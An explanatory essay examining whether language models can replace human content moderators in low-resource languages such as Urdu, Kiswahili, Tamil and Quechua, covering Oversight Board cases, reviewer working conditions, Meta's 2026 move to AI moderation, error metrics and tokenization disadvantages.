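# Can language models stand in for human moderators in low-resource languages?

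## What moderators decide and what makes a language low-resource

Content moderation means checking posts on an online platform against its written rules and removing or restricting those that break them. Large platforms divide this work between software and paid human reviewers, many of whom work for outside contractors. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the US digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, reports that Facebook has more than 15,000 outsourced reviewers, who review about 3 million posts a day. Reviewers told the researchers that they each handle 700 to 1,000 items a day, or one every 30 to 40 seconds or so over an eight-hour shift.

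Platforms are now moving part of this work to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (updated March 2026) that its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. In many of those languages, there is very little for a model to learn from. Whether a model can do a reviewer's work in them depends on what that work involves. A single post illustrates most of it.

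### One post, from report to appeal

In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, wrote on its Facebook page that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools and colleges for girls and women in Afghanistan. The post drew about 300 views. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) documents what happened to it in unusual detail. The Board is an independent body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions and can overturn them.

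On 20 January a user clicked "report post" but never finished the complaint. The click still triggered a classifier, a program that scores posts for likely rule-breaking, and the score sent the post to a reviewer who read Urdu. Meta lists the Taliban as a terrorist organisation, and its policy banned "praise" of such organisations, which included speaking positively about them. The policy allowed people to report on them, but the default was to remove a post if the poster's intention was unclear. The reviewer decided the post was "praise" and removed it the same day.

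Meta then recorded two strikes against the page's administrator, one standard and one severe, stopped that person from creating public content for three days, and withheld livestreaming and advertising for longer. Penalties for ordinary violations are lighter. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, as it stood in November 2024, a first strike usually brings a warning and a tenth brings a 30-day ban on creating content. Some removals bring no strike, because under Meta's *Counting strikes*, whether Meta applies one depends on the severity, context and date of the post.

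The administrator appealed the next day, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer made the same mistake. The post then entered a queue that Meta keeps for catching its own wrongful removals. Software ranks the posts in that queue by expected reach and likelihood of error, among other things, and people review as many as capacity allows. Fewer than 50 of these reviewers read Urdu, and the post ranked too low for anyone to reach it. Meta looked at it again only after the Board took the case. It then accepted that the post was news reporting and restored it on 25 February, five weeks after removing it. Meta could not explain why two reviewers had made the wrong decision. Reviewers record which policy a post violates, but they don't have to give their reasons.

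According to Meta's November 2024 description of its process, software checks each new post and decides the clear cases, while people review posts whose sentiment, language or imagery is harder to interpret. Meta prioritizes posts for human review by their severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to violate its rules. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described automatic removal only when a violation was nearly certain. Meta also uses software to send posts to reviewers who know the language, and trains the software on their decisions. A language with few reviewers therefore produces few training examples for the next classifier.

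Rosen (2021) announced in *Users Can Now Appeal Content Left Up on Facebook or Instagram* that users could also ask the Board to review posts that Facebook had declined to remove. The newspaper suffered over-removal, the removal of a post that breaks no rule. The opposite failure is under-protection, where a post that breaks the rules stays up and harms the people it targets.

### Three jobs for a model

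A language model could make the final decision on a post, sort posts for human reviewers, or moderate a language that no reviewer reads. It may well be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

In the newspaper's case, people made the final decision twice and were wrong both times. A model that replaces them should therefore be compared with the reviewers a platform actually employs, working at the speed it requires, rather than held to a standard of perfection.

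Sorting, or triage, leaves more room for error, because a model can misjudge many individual posts and still be useful as long as the harmful ones land near the top of the queue. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that separating hard cases from easy ones is a better use of language models than pursuing higher accuracy. But triage can also fail, and its failures are harder to see. No one decided against the newspaper in the correction queue, but the software's ranking kept its post from reaching anyone who could have corrected the mistake.

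Quechua is a group of Indigenous languages with around 10 million speakers in the Andes. Elswah and colleagues learned that one major social media company had brought in Indigenous-language moderators only a few years earlier, and they could not establish who had handled Quechua posts before that. Some users wrote in Quechua instead of Spanish because they had found that it often went unmoderated. For Quechua, the alternative to a model may be no review at all, so even a model too weak to replace a competent reviewer could be an improvement. But it could also be worse than no review if it removes too many harmless posts.

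### Few data, not few speakers

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled examples to train on, however many people speak it. A labelled example is a post that somebody has marked as, say, hateful or harmless. Researchers use the term "low-resource" loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found definitions based variously on politics and money, on the availability of speakers, experts and devices, on data and tools, and on how much say communities have in the technology. Lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, at 39.8%.

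A low-resource language can still have many speakers. Urdu has about 246 million and is the tenth most spoken language in the world. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from nine editions of the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, a leading venue for this research. They found none devoted to Urdu or to Bengali, the seventh most spoken language. They found five or six on German, four or five on Italian and three or four on Dutch, all of which have far fewer speakers than Urdu. The search would miss a paper that used Urdu data without mentioning it in the title or abstract, though most readers looking for Urdu research would miss it too.

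Urdu has more resources than some other low-resource languages, however. In *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, Zubair, Saeed and Asif (2026) had more than 72,000 labelled comments to work with. A good result in Urdu is therefore weak evidence that a model would do well in a language with a few hundred labelled posts, or none.

Even where data exist, they may not match the way people write, partly because of dialects. The everyday word for "now" is *daba* in Moroccan Arabic and *tawa* in Tunisian Arabic, and a model trained on formal Arabic may have had few examples of either. Spelling can also vary within a single dialect, as it does in Quechua, which is mainly a spoken language.

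Some languages also use more than one script. An Urdu speaker can write "how are you?" as آپ کیسے ہیں؟ in Nastaliq, the usual style of the Perso-Arabic script for Urdu, or as *aap kaise hain?* in Latin letters. Zubair and colleagues point out that the Latin form, Roman Urdu, has no consistent spelling. An Urdu speaker could also write the same question as *aap kese hen?*

Code-switching is the mixing of two or more languages in one message. *Meeting kal hai, please time par aana* means "the meeting is tomorrow, please come on time", and a speaker of Urdu and English could send it without noticing the switch. For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 experts on harmful content in low-resource languages. They report that tools for collecting posts often labelled mixed or romanised text as English because it used Latin letters. Kara-Isitt and colleagues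 found no dedicated hate speech dataset for Nastaliq Urdu mixed with English.

### Counting the errors in 100 posts

Suppose native speakers read 100 posts and decide 10 of them break a rule. A model then flags 12 of the same 100 posts.

| | Breaks the rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model flags the post | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Model leaves the post | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

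The base rate is the share of all posts that break the rule (here 10 of 100, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule (8 of 12, or 67%). Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags (8 of 10, or 80%), and the other two are misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags (4 of 90, or 4.4%).

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same four mistakes, but the false positive rate measures them against all acceptable posts and precision against all flagged posts. A third of the posts this model flags break no rules, even though its false positive rate is only 4.4%. Real platforms usually have a base rate far below 10%, so precision there would be even lower at the same false positive rate.

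Many studies report a single number, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The model in the table has an F1 score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures. A model that flagged all 100 posts would have perfect recall and 10% precision, which gives an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 score of 0.18. A study with several labels may compute F1 for each label and average the results, which gives the macro-F1. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is less informative when harm is uncommon. The model in the table scores 94%, but a model that never flagged anything would score 90%.

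An F1 score doesn't show how a platform has chosen to balance missed harm against false alarms. If the platform lowers its threshold for flagging posts, it catches more harm but also flags more innocent people. Huang treats this as a decision about values that no metric can settle, and adds that it matters who bears the errors. Even a system that is right 99.99% of the time would be worrying if its few mistakes fell mostly on minorities. Similarly, a system can have an excellent worldwide average and still do badly in a language that accounts for a tiny share of posts.

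### Why there is no answer key

In the table, the native speakers' verdicts count as correct. In practice native speakers disagree, so researchers often have two or more of them label the same posts and then measure how much they agree. Raw agreement makes the labels look more reliable than they are, because most posts are harmless, and two people who nearly always answer "harmless" will nearly always agree.

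Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of the same 100 posts as hateful, but only 6 of those posts are the same. They also agree on 86 harmless posts, so pₒ is 0.92. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56, well below the raw agreement of 0.92. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more annotators by averaging the agreement between pairs of them and estimating chance agreement from the overall share of each label.

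A low kappa can come from careless annotators, vague instructions, or posts on which sensible people differ. Huang discusses the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead", which an American may take as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers fan and a Dutch reader may take as a wartime slur. More training would not settle this disagreement, because the annotators would need to know who was speaking and to whom.

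Platforms have the same problem with their own staff. In July 2021 a Facebook user in Ethiopia wrote in Amharic that Tigrayan civilians had helped rebel forces commit atrocities in the town of Raya Kobo. The Oversight Board's *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo* recounts that a classifier scored the post too low for automatic removal, and two Amharic-speaking reviewers then called it hate speech. After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the post again, decided that it broke no rule, and restored it. The Board concluded that the post broke Meta's rule against unverifiable rumours that add to the risk of imminent violence, rather than its rule against hate speech.

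Even the translations differed on what teachers, health professionals and merchants had done. In the version from Meta's regional team, Tigrayans in these jobs were leading the rebels to their victims, while in an outside vendor's version, local people in these jobs had supplied the information.

A model that labeled the post "hate speech" would have agreed with the reviewers but not with Meta. The Board would have agreed that the post should be removed, but under a different rule. A model's reported accuracy measures how often it agrees with particular people, so who they were matters as much as the score.

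### Hate speech and offensive language

Hate speech is abuse of people for belonging to a protected group. Meta's definition in 2021, as the Oversight Board quoted it, covered grounds such as ethnicity, religion, caste, sex, sexual orientation and disability. Merely offensive language is rude or vulgar but doesn't target people on such grounds. Calling a referee an idiot is offensive, but calling everyone of the referee's nationality idiots is hate speech. Because the insult is the same, the annotator or the model has to work out whom it is aimed at, which can take local knowledge. On a platform that bans hate speech but tolerates rudeness, confusing the two means either removing posts that the rules allow or leaving up abuse that they ban.

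Datasets draw the line between hateful and offensive speech in different places, or not at all. Kara-Isitt and colleagues had to fit six datasets into three labels: hate, offensive and normal. They labelled threats as hate because of their severity, and insults and profanity as offensive. They acknowledge that the original labels did not capture whether the target was a protected group. A threat to a neighbour over a parking space could therefore be labelled hate, and an insult aimed at a religious minority could be labelled offensive. If researchers score a model against labels like these, some of its apparent errors will come from differences in how the categories are defined.

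Most research on moderation in low-resource languages deals with hate speech in written text. Much less covers video, scams or threats, and the findings on hate speech may not transfer to them. Companies often moderate video through its captions, transcripts and subtitles, according to Shahid and colleagues, so a bad transcript of spoken Tamil can lead to a wrong decision even if the model judges text well. Detecting scams may depend less on language. Meta says its new systems caught a fake sporting goods site, where the signs of fraud were an imitation web address and a genuine logo beside unusually low prices.

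## Who reviews these languages today and what is replacing them

Studies that test models usually score them against native-speaker annotators, who have written guidelines and time to think. Platforms rarely use reviewers like that. A post from the Gulf may go to a Tunisian moderator who has about half a minute to review it. A model can do much worse than the annotators and still make fewer mistakes than that moderator.

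Whether users gain or lose when a model replaces human reviewers therefore depends on who those reviewers are and how they work. Platforms disclose little about this, and their contractors require staff to keep it secret.

### Four languages in ten countries

Elswah and colleagues spent 18 months trying to find out who reviews content in Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. They interviewed reviewers, users, creators, campaigners and company representatives, held roundtables with language technology researchers, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users between April 2024 and March 2025. For the Kiswahili part, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) surveyed 143 users and interviewed 23 people in Kenya and Tanzania.

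| Language | Speakers | Countries surveyed | Users who had content removed or restricted | Users worried about hate speech |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Maghrebi Arabic | 100 million | Algeria, Morocco, Tunisia | 41% | 77% |
| Kiswahili | 80 million | Kenya, Tanzania | 22% | 76% |
| Tamil | 80 million | India, Sri Lanka | 58% | 82% |
| Quechua | 10 million | Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru | 42% | 77% |

These percentages aren't error rates, because some of the removals were surely correct. Kiswahili users often said they had broken the rules. Two-thirds of the Tamil users who had lost content thought the platform wanted to silence them, but they had no way of checking. The survey does show that people complain of both kinds of failure. In every language most respondents worried about hate speech, and in all but Kiswahili most also worried about platforms removing content.

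According to the interviews, four outsourcing firms dominated the moderation work: Teleperformance, Majorel (which Teleperformance later bought), Sama and Concentrix. They ran offices in Kenya, Morocco, Tunisia and Peru for Meta, TikTok or both. The researchers could not identify the firms that handle Tamil.

Reviewers said that job adverts had mentioned "customer service" or "data annotation", and that interviewers had asked them little or nothing about the region they would be moderating. Applicants for Kiswahili work had to pass an English test. Training usually lasted two weeks and used mostly Western examples, including the pages of US celebrities. It ended with tests of dialect and policy, which reviewers described as easy.

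### Hired for one language, assigned many

Reviewers often judged posts from places they didn't know. In the Maghreb, vendors gave them posts from across the Arab world. In East Africa, vendors hired mainly Kenyans, partly to avoid dealing with visas, so Kenyans judged most Tanzanian posts too. They also reviewed English posts from the United States, Britain and Canada. Quechua reviewers handled very different varieties of Quechua, as well as Spanish posts from all over South America.

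Some reviewers saw only a machine translation of the post. In the Tamil study, reviewers received posts in English, and nobody told them what language the author had used. A representative of one social media company said that it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. A person still made the decision in these cases, but could not tell if the translation had turned a slur into an ordinary noun.

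The loss from switching to a language model therefore depends on who was reviewing the posts before. If a competent Tamil speaker was reading Tamil posts, users lose that person's judgement, but a model that reads Tamil directly might well do better than an English speaker reading machine translations. Elswah and colleagues reported in June 2025 that companies were already using language models for both Quechua and Spanish. This surprised many of the linguists and developers they consulted, who thought the technology wasn't ready for Quechua.

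The rules also cause errors. Meta, X and YouTube generally apply one set of rules worldwide, while TikTok adapts some of its rules to each region. TikTok allowed Kenyan creators to post about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, but required reviewers to remove the same content when it came from Tanzania. It would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it was posted from a Gulf country but allow it if it was posted from Tunisia. Reviewers said they often forgot which rules applied where, and many could not remember them during their interviews. This part of the job should be easier for a model, since software can supply the right country's rule with every post.

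A model would not have this advantage where the rule is missing. Quechua reviewers worked from rules that a company had translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. They left some harmful posts up because the Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent, so they couldn't point to a clear violation. A model that followed the same rules would leave those posts up too.

### Judging videos in an unknown language

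Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker, reviewed videos for TikTok in Kenya. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) retells his account, which The Christian Science Monitor reported in March 2026. His queue held videos from across Africa in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages that he did not understand. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and he took it down if many people had reported it.

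When Tsegay couldn't understand a video, his method left the decision to whoever could gather the most complaints. A video of a man sitting at a desk and calmly calling in Kikuyu for an attack on his neighbours would stay up until enough viewers complained, while a politician's opponents could get a harmless speech taken down if enough of them reported it. This is a real danger, because Elswah and colleagues found that Kiswahili and Maghrebi Arabic users often organised mass reporting to force platforms to remove posts, only some of which deserved removal.

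This is one man's account, and he has a stake in the matter. He worked for Teleperformance Kenya and led union organising there, according to Platform.coop's short biography *Bereket A. Tsegay*. Chamisa also has a stake, as the founder of a company that builds moderation software for African-language video. But the account fits what reviewers elsewhere told Elswah's team, and probably no one could have judged those videos much better without understanding them.

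Tsegay relied on images and user reports to review Kikuyu videos. A model with no grasp of Kikuyu would have to do the same, but a modest grasp would be enough to beat his method. TikTok told the Monitor that it combines technology with human reviewers in many languages and is constantly adding more, but it declined to say which African languages its AI covers.

Facebook's African operation also relied on few people for many languages. According to a report quoted by Nieman Lab, a single Sama office in Nairobi had reviewed Facebook posts for all of Sub-Saharan Africa since 2019. Its employees spoke at least 11 African languages, and the continent has more than 2,000. The office lost more than 200 reviewer jobs in January 2023. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers* notes that the cuts particularly affected reviewers handling additional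 languages such as Hausa and Zulu.

### Quotas, pay and distress

Reviewers who do know the language still have to work fast. Those who missed their daily quota told Elswah and colleagues that this lowered their performance scores and therefore their income. Some had one hour of breaks a day, which included any time they took to recover from a disturbing video.

Employers in Kenya used software to enforce the pace, according to workers' accounts in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026). The workers said it tracked their tasks per hour, decision speed, idle time and accuracy. Employers used the scores to set shifts and bonuses and to decide whose contracts to renew. One worker, identified by the pseudonym Vivian, said that even minor disagreements with the automated quality checks could affect her bonus. Reviewers in her position have a reason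 to give the answer they expect the software to accept, even when they disagree with it.

Others described spending months "on the bench", suspended without pay but still on call. The article draws on a survey circulated in private Telegram and WhatsApp groups, so it shows that these practices exist but not how common they are.

One of these workers, Aman, comes from Ethiopia's Tigray region. During the war there, he had to review large amounts of footage from it. He knew the region and the conflict as few reviewers could, but he was still unsure whether much of the material was hate speech or news. He had to decide yes or no immediately, which he said hurt his accuracy scores and his bonus. He also described lasting psychological harm and reviewers' fears for their families' safety. Local knowledge makes for better decisions, but it can also make the work much more painful. Within weeks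 of starting, another Ethiopian, whom Coda Story (2023) called Wabe, recognised friends in the Facebook material he was reviewing.

Outsourced reviewers are paid little. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) put the base wage of Meta's outsourced reviewers in Ghana at £65 a month, and found that performance bonuses could make up as much as a quarter of total pay. Meta told the Bureau that it requires its contractors to pay fairly. Sama's Facebook reviewers in Nairobi had earned $429 a month, according to *'They should care about us'*, an earlier Christian Science Monitor report on their lawsuit against Meta. When so much of a small income depends on targets, reviewers have little incentive to spend five minutes on a difficult post.

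None of these studies measured how often the reviewers were wrong. Their accounts give good reasons to expect many errors, particularly in unfamiliar dialects, but no error rate to compare a model against. Companies could also change most of the causes by hiring Tanzanians to review Tanzanian posts, training reviewers for longer or lowering the quota. A model that makes fewer errors than rushed reviewers might still make more than the same company's reviewers would under better conditions.

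JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million users, relies mainly on human reviewers, gives them posts in their native language and takes account of each country's laws and customs. Elswah and colleagues report that its users were largely satisfied, but question whether the approach could work at a much larger scale. In the Tamil study, some US-based forums and Indian social media companies hired native speakers to review posts and draft the rules.

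### Meta replaces its reviewers

In a quarterly report in May 2025, Meta said it was beginning to see language models operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas" (quoted by the US public radio station WYSU, 2025). A policy area is a subject such as drugs or hate speech, so the claim was about topics rather than languages.

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. It said that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) named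 Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied reviewers. Meta employed thousands of contractors for this work, and Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that the company did not say how many it would cut.

Meta promised to deploy each system only after seeing it consistently outperform current methods. It did not say whether a system had to do so in every language or only overall. If only overall performance counts, Meta could deploy a system that is much better than current methods in English but worse in Tamil.

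In the announcement, Meta also claimed coverage of languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages before. Within days, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the four co-chairs of the Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), misreported this as "98% of the languages spoken by people online". A small fraction of the world's languages could reach 98% of people, especially if Meta counts everyone who speaks at least one of them. A Peruvian who speaks Quechua and Spanish would then count as covered even if the system could not handle Quechua. Meta did not list the languages or explain how it had counted, and a system can cover a language without judging posts in it well.

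The co-chairs thought the systems could improve moderation in low-resource languages, reduce wrongful removals and spare reviewers some of the worst material. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish test results showing how its models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

In May 2026 Meta cut 8,000 jobs. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network that campaigns on digital rights, argued in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that the cuts reached the teams responsible for platform safety and would do the most damage where weak moderation had already led to violence.

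In June the Financial Times reported that language models at Meta had taken over about half of the requests that would once have gone to human reviewers. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of the change to 2025, so much of it may have come before the March announcement. The Financial Times put the expected savings at billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and said its models did better work. The press accounts don't show which languages these requests were in.

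Meta had been using Google's Gemini models for moderation and told staff to move to its own model, Muse Spark. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the training material included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Those decisions are sensible examples if they were good, but a model that learned from the failed appeal of the Urdu newspaper in Hyderabad would learn to treat news reporting as praise. A few bad examples would matter more in a language with few reviewers, where they could make up much of the training data, than in English, where good examples would far outnumber them. Meta may well filter out doubtful decisions before training, though there is no mention of this in the press accounts.

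Employees told the Financial Times that the models were removing or hiding harmless posts, that the rollout was too fast and that Meta had too few ways to measure the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

In November, more employees told the Guardian about "skeleton teams" and said that the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and often took down posts that broke no rules. Users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected than before. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that some teams were down to two-thirds or half of their former size, but *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24, 2026) describes cuts of half or two-thirds.

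These employees are better placed than most outsiders to see what is going wrong, and their complaint about languages other than English is consistent with the shortage of training data. But the press accounts don't count errors in any language or compare the current system with the reviewers who used to do the work. Even if many decisions about Kiswahili posts are wrong now, just as many may have been wrong in 2024.

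bdnews24 also gives figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is a steep rise, though a group like this can only count the cases it hears about, and the total isn't divided by language.

### What other platforms have done

TikTok already leaves most detection to software. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the company removed about 188.3 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, and automated systems detected 97.4% of them. In Kenya it removed 750,185 videos, 99.8% of them before anyone reported them. Chamisa reports 592,000 for the same quarter of 2025, so Kenyan removals rose by about 27% in a year.

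The 99.8% figure covers only videos that TikTok removed, so it does not measure how much harm TikTok catches. A threat in Dinka that neither the software nor any user flagged would not lower it. The rise in removals is also hard to interpret, since it could come from more videos, more harm, better detection or more mistakes.

TikTok also restored about 6.3 million videos after successful appeals, roughly 3% of the quarter's removals. The true share of wrongful removals is probably higher, because many people never appeal. Jackson Busolo, a Kenyan who posts about politics in Swahili, appealed when his TikTok account disappeared in February 2025. He got it back but never learned why it had disappeared or been restored.

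The TikTok figures do not separate language models from older classifiers, so they cannot show whether TikTok is making the same change as Meta. X had cut its safety staff earlier. According to APC, the company dismantled much of its safety work after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, which also left fewer people to read posts.

### How an average can hide small languages

Meta's main evidence that its models outperform people is two averages. It told the Guardian in November that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. The Decoder had reported the same figures in June. In the statements the press quoted, Meta did not say who decided what counted as a mistake, which languages it tested or whether the human reviewers could read them.

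Suppose all of that was in order and the 13% is exactly right. It still wouldn't show what happened in small languages. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Decisions | Errors by people | Errors by the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large languages | 9,500 | 95 | 76 |
| Small languages | 500 | 5 | 11 |
| All languages | 10,000 | 100 | 87 |

The model makes 87 errors where human reviewers made 100. Its errors fall by 20% in the large languages but more than double in the small ones, from 5 to 11. The human reviewers were wrong 1% of the time in both groups. The model is wrong 0.8% of the time in large languages and 2.2% of the time in small ones, so it introduces a difference in safety between the two groups.

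The general relation is:

R = (1 − s) × L + s × K

R is the model's errors divided by people's errors across all languages. L is the same ratio for large languages, K is the same ratio for small languages, and s is the share of people's errors made in small languages. In the example, s is 0.05, L is 0.80 and K is 2.2, so R is 0.87.

Meta has published only R, which is consistent with both good and bad results for small languages. With s still at 0.05, if the model cut errors in large languages by 11% (L = 0.89), K would be about 0.5, meaning that errors in small languages had halved. If it cut errors in large languages by 20%, small languages did badly. The good outcome is plausible, because a model has plenty of room to improve on a reviewer who was guessing, as Tsegay had to.

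The second average has the same weakness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people found 950 violations in large languages and 50 in small ones, and the model found 1,070 and 30. The model found 10% more violations in total but 40% fewer in the small languages.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also gives a worldwide figure for wrongful removals, less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter of 2025. Meta calls this "enforcement precision", but it divides its mistakes by all posts, nearly all of which were harmless and stayed up, rather than by the posts it removed. In another invented example, if people produced 100 billion posts and Meta removed 200 million, 90 million of them wrongly, it could report an error rate of 0.09% even though 45% of its removals were mistakes.

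The worldwide figure is even less informative about a small language. If one post in 10,000 is in a given language, Meta could remove every post in that language and raise the worldwide figure by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Separate figures for each language would settle the matter, but Meta gives none in its March announcement, its summary of the H1 2026 reports or the statements the press quoted. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to break down some accuracy figures by official EU language, but that requirement does not cover Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil or Quechua.

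## How a language model judges a post in a language it has seen little of

Meta's averages don't show how well its systems work in Tamil or Kiswahili, but researchers have studied how language models handle languages like these. A model can often understand a language it has seen little of, because much of what it learns from English carries over. But some languages are at a disadvantage because of how software splits up their text before the model processes it.

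### How text becomes tokens

A language model works with tokens, which are numbered pieces of text from a fixed list. GPT-5's list has about 200,000 entries. A common English word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. Developers often build the list by byte-pair encoding. The software starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large sample of text, adds the merged pair to the list, and repeats until the list is full. In English, *t* and *h* soon merge into *th*, and then *th* and *e* into *the*. As *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out, English and other large languages dominate the sample, so their words and word parts fill most of the list.

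Other scripts can break into very small pieces. An Amharic letter takes three bytes to store, so if the list has no entry for it, that one letter can become three tokens. Researchers measure the disadvantage as a ratio:

premium = tokens per word in the language / tokens per word in English

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, calculated this premium for 20 African languages, using translations of the same sentences. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, the median premium was 1.88, but it was 7.4 for Amharic and 8.9 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. At about 1.2 tokens per English word, a premium of 7.4 means nearly nine tokens for every Amharic word. The ratio somewhat overstates the extra cost, because an Amharic or Zulu word often expresses what takes several words in English. Still, a platform that pays by the token would pay several times as much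 to moderate Amharic as English. Google's Gemma 4 had the best tokenizer of those Somide compared, with an average premium of 2.38, against 3.31 for GPT-4's.

Some tokenizer problems are easy to fix. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a tokenizer for English and Nepali that used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. The researchers twice added more Nepali text, assuming the tokenizer needed it, but this made no difference. The cause was a splitting rule from GPT-2 (2019) that allowed only letters inside a word. Nepali writes many vowels as signs attached to consonants, and the rule didn't count these signs as letters, so it cut words at every one. OpenAI had already corrected the rule for GPT-4o.

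Splitting words into more tokens may also make models less accurate. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word, though only 12 of these results were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word. But languages whose words split into many tokens usually also have little training text, and the study did not separate the two effects.

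A comparison of two of the models suggests that tokens are only part of the problem. According to Somide, the early 2025 versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a tokenizer. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It averaged 67% in the African languages and V3 averaged 54%, although their English scores were almost the same.

### What carries over from English

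The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which adjust them based on the surrounding text. The first layers largely process features specific to the post's language. In the middle layers, sentences with the same meaning tend to have similar lists, even in different languages. The last layers turn the lists back into words of one language. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) cites a 2024 study consistent with this, which found that the neurons that responded to only one language were mostly in the first and last layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reviews other studies, which found that the middle layers often predict an English word before the word in the target language.

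Suppose a model has learned from English posts that "burn them out of their homes" is a call for violence. If its first layers map a Kikuyu sentence to roughly the same meaning, it can recognise the threat without having seen a labelled Kikuyu example. It also only has to output a label, not write Kikuyu, which helps because models are much worse at writing African languages than at understanding them.

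The weak point is vocabulary. A model can learn a common word from thousands of contexts, but it may have seen a local slur or a nickname for an ethnic group only a few times. According to *Tracing Multilingual Representations*, models share some grammatical features across languages but appear to handle word meanings in ways more specific to each language. A model could therefore follow the grammar of a threat but misread the noun that identifies the target.

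### How much of each language models have seen

*The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 models and found support for 42 of about 2,000 African languages. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy appeared consistently, and the models handled 3 of the 23 scripts in active use on the continent.

The figure of 42 comes mainly from smaller, older models whose developers published lists of languages. The developers of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 did not clearly document theirs, so we can infer little from the count about what the largest models can read. The count also leaves out some specialised research models, including two mentioned in *The African Languages Lab* (2025), SERENGETI and Cheetah, that support about 517 African languages. Developers can list a language even if their model was trained on very little text in it.

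The amount of text is more informative. FineWeb2 is a large public collection of web pages in languages other than English, which developers use to train models. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found that Russian accounts for 13.3% of its documents and all African languages together for less than 0.5%. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study of software that detects toxic posts, lists 605 million documents in Russian, 5.5 million in Tamil and 280,000 in Amharic, or about 2,160 Russian documents for every Amharic one.

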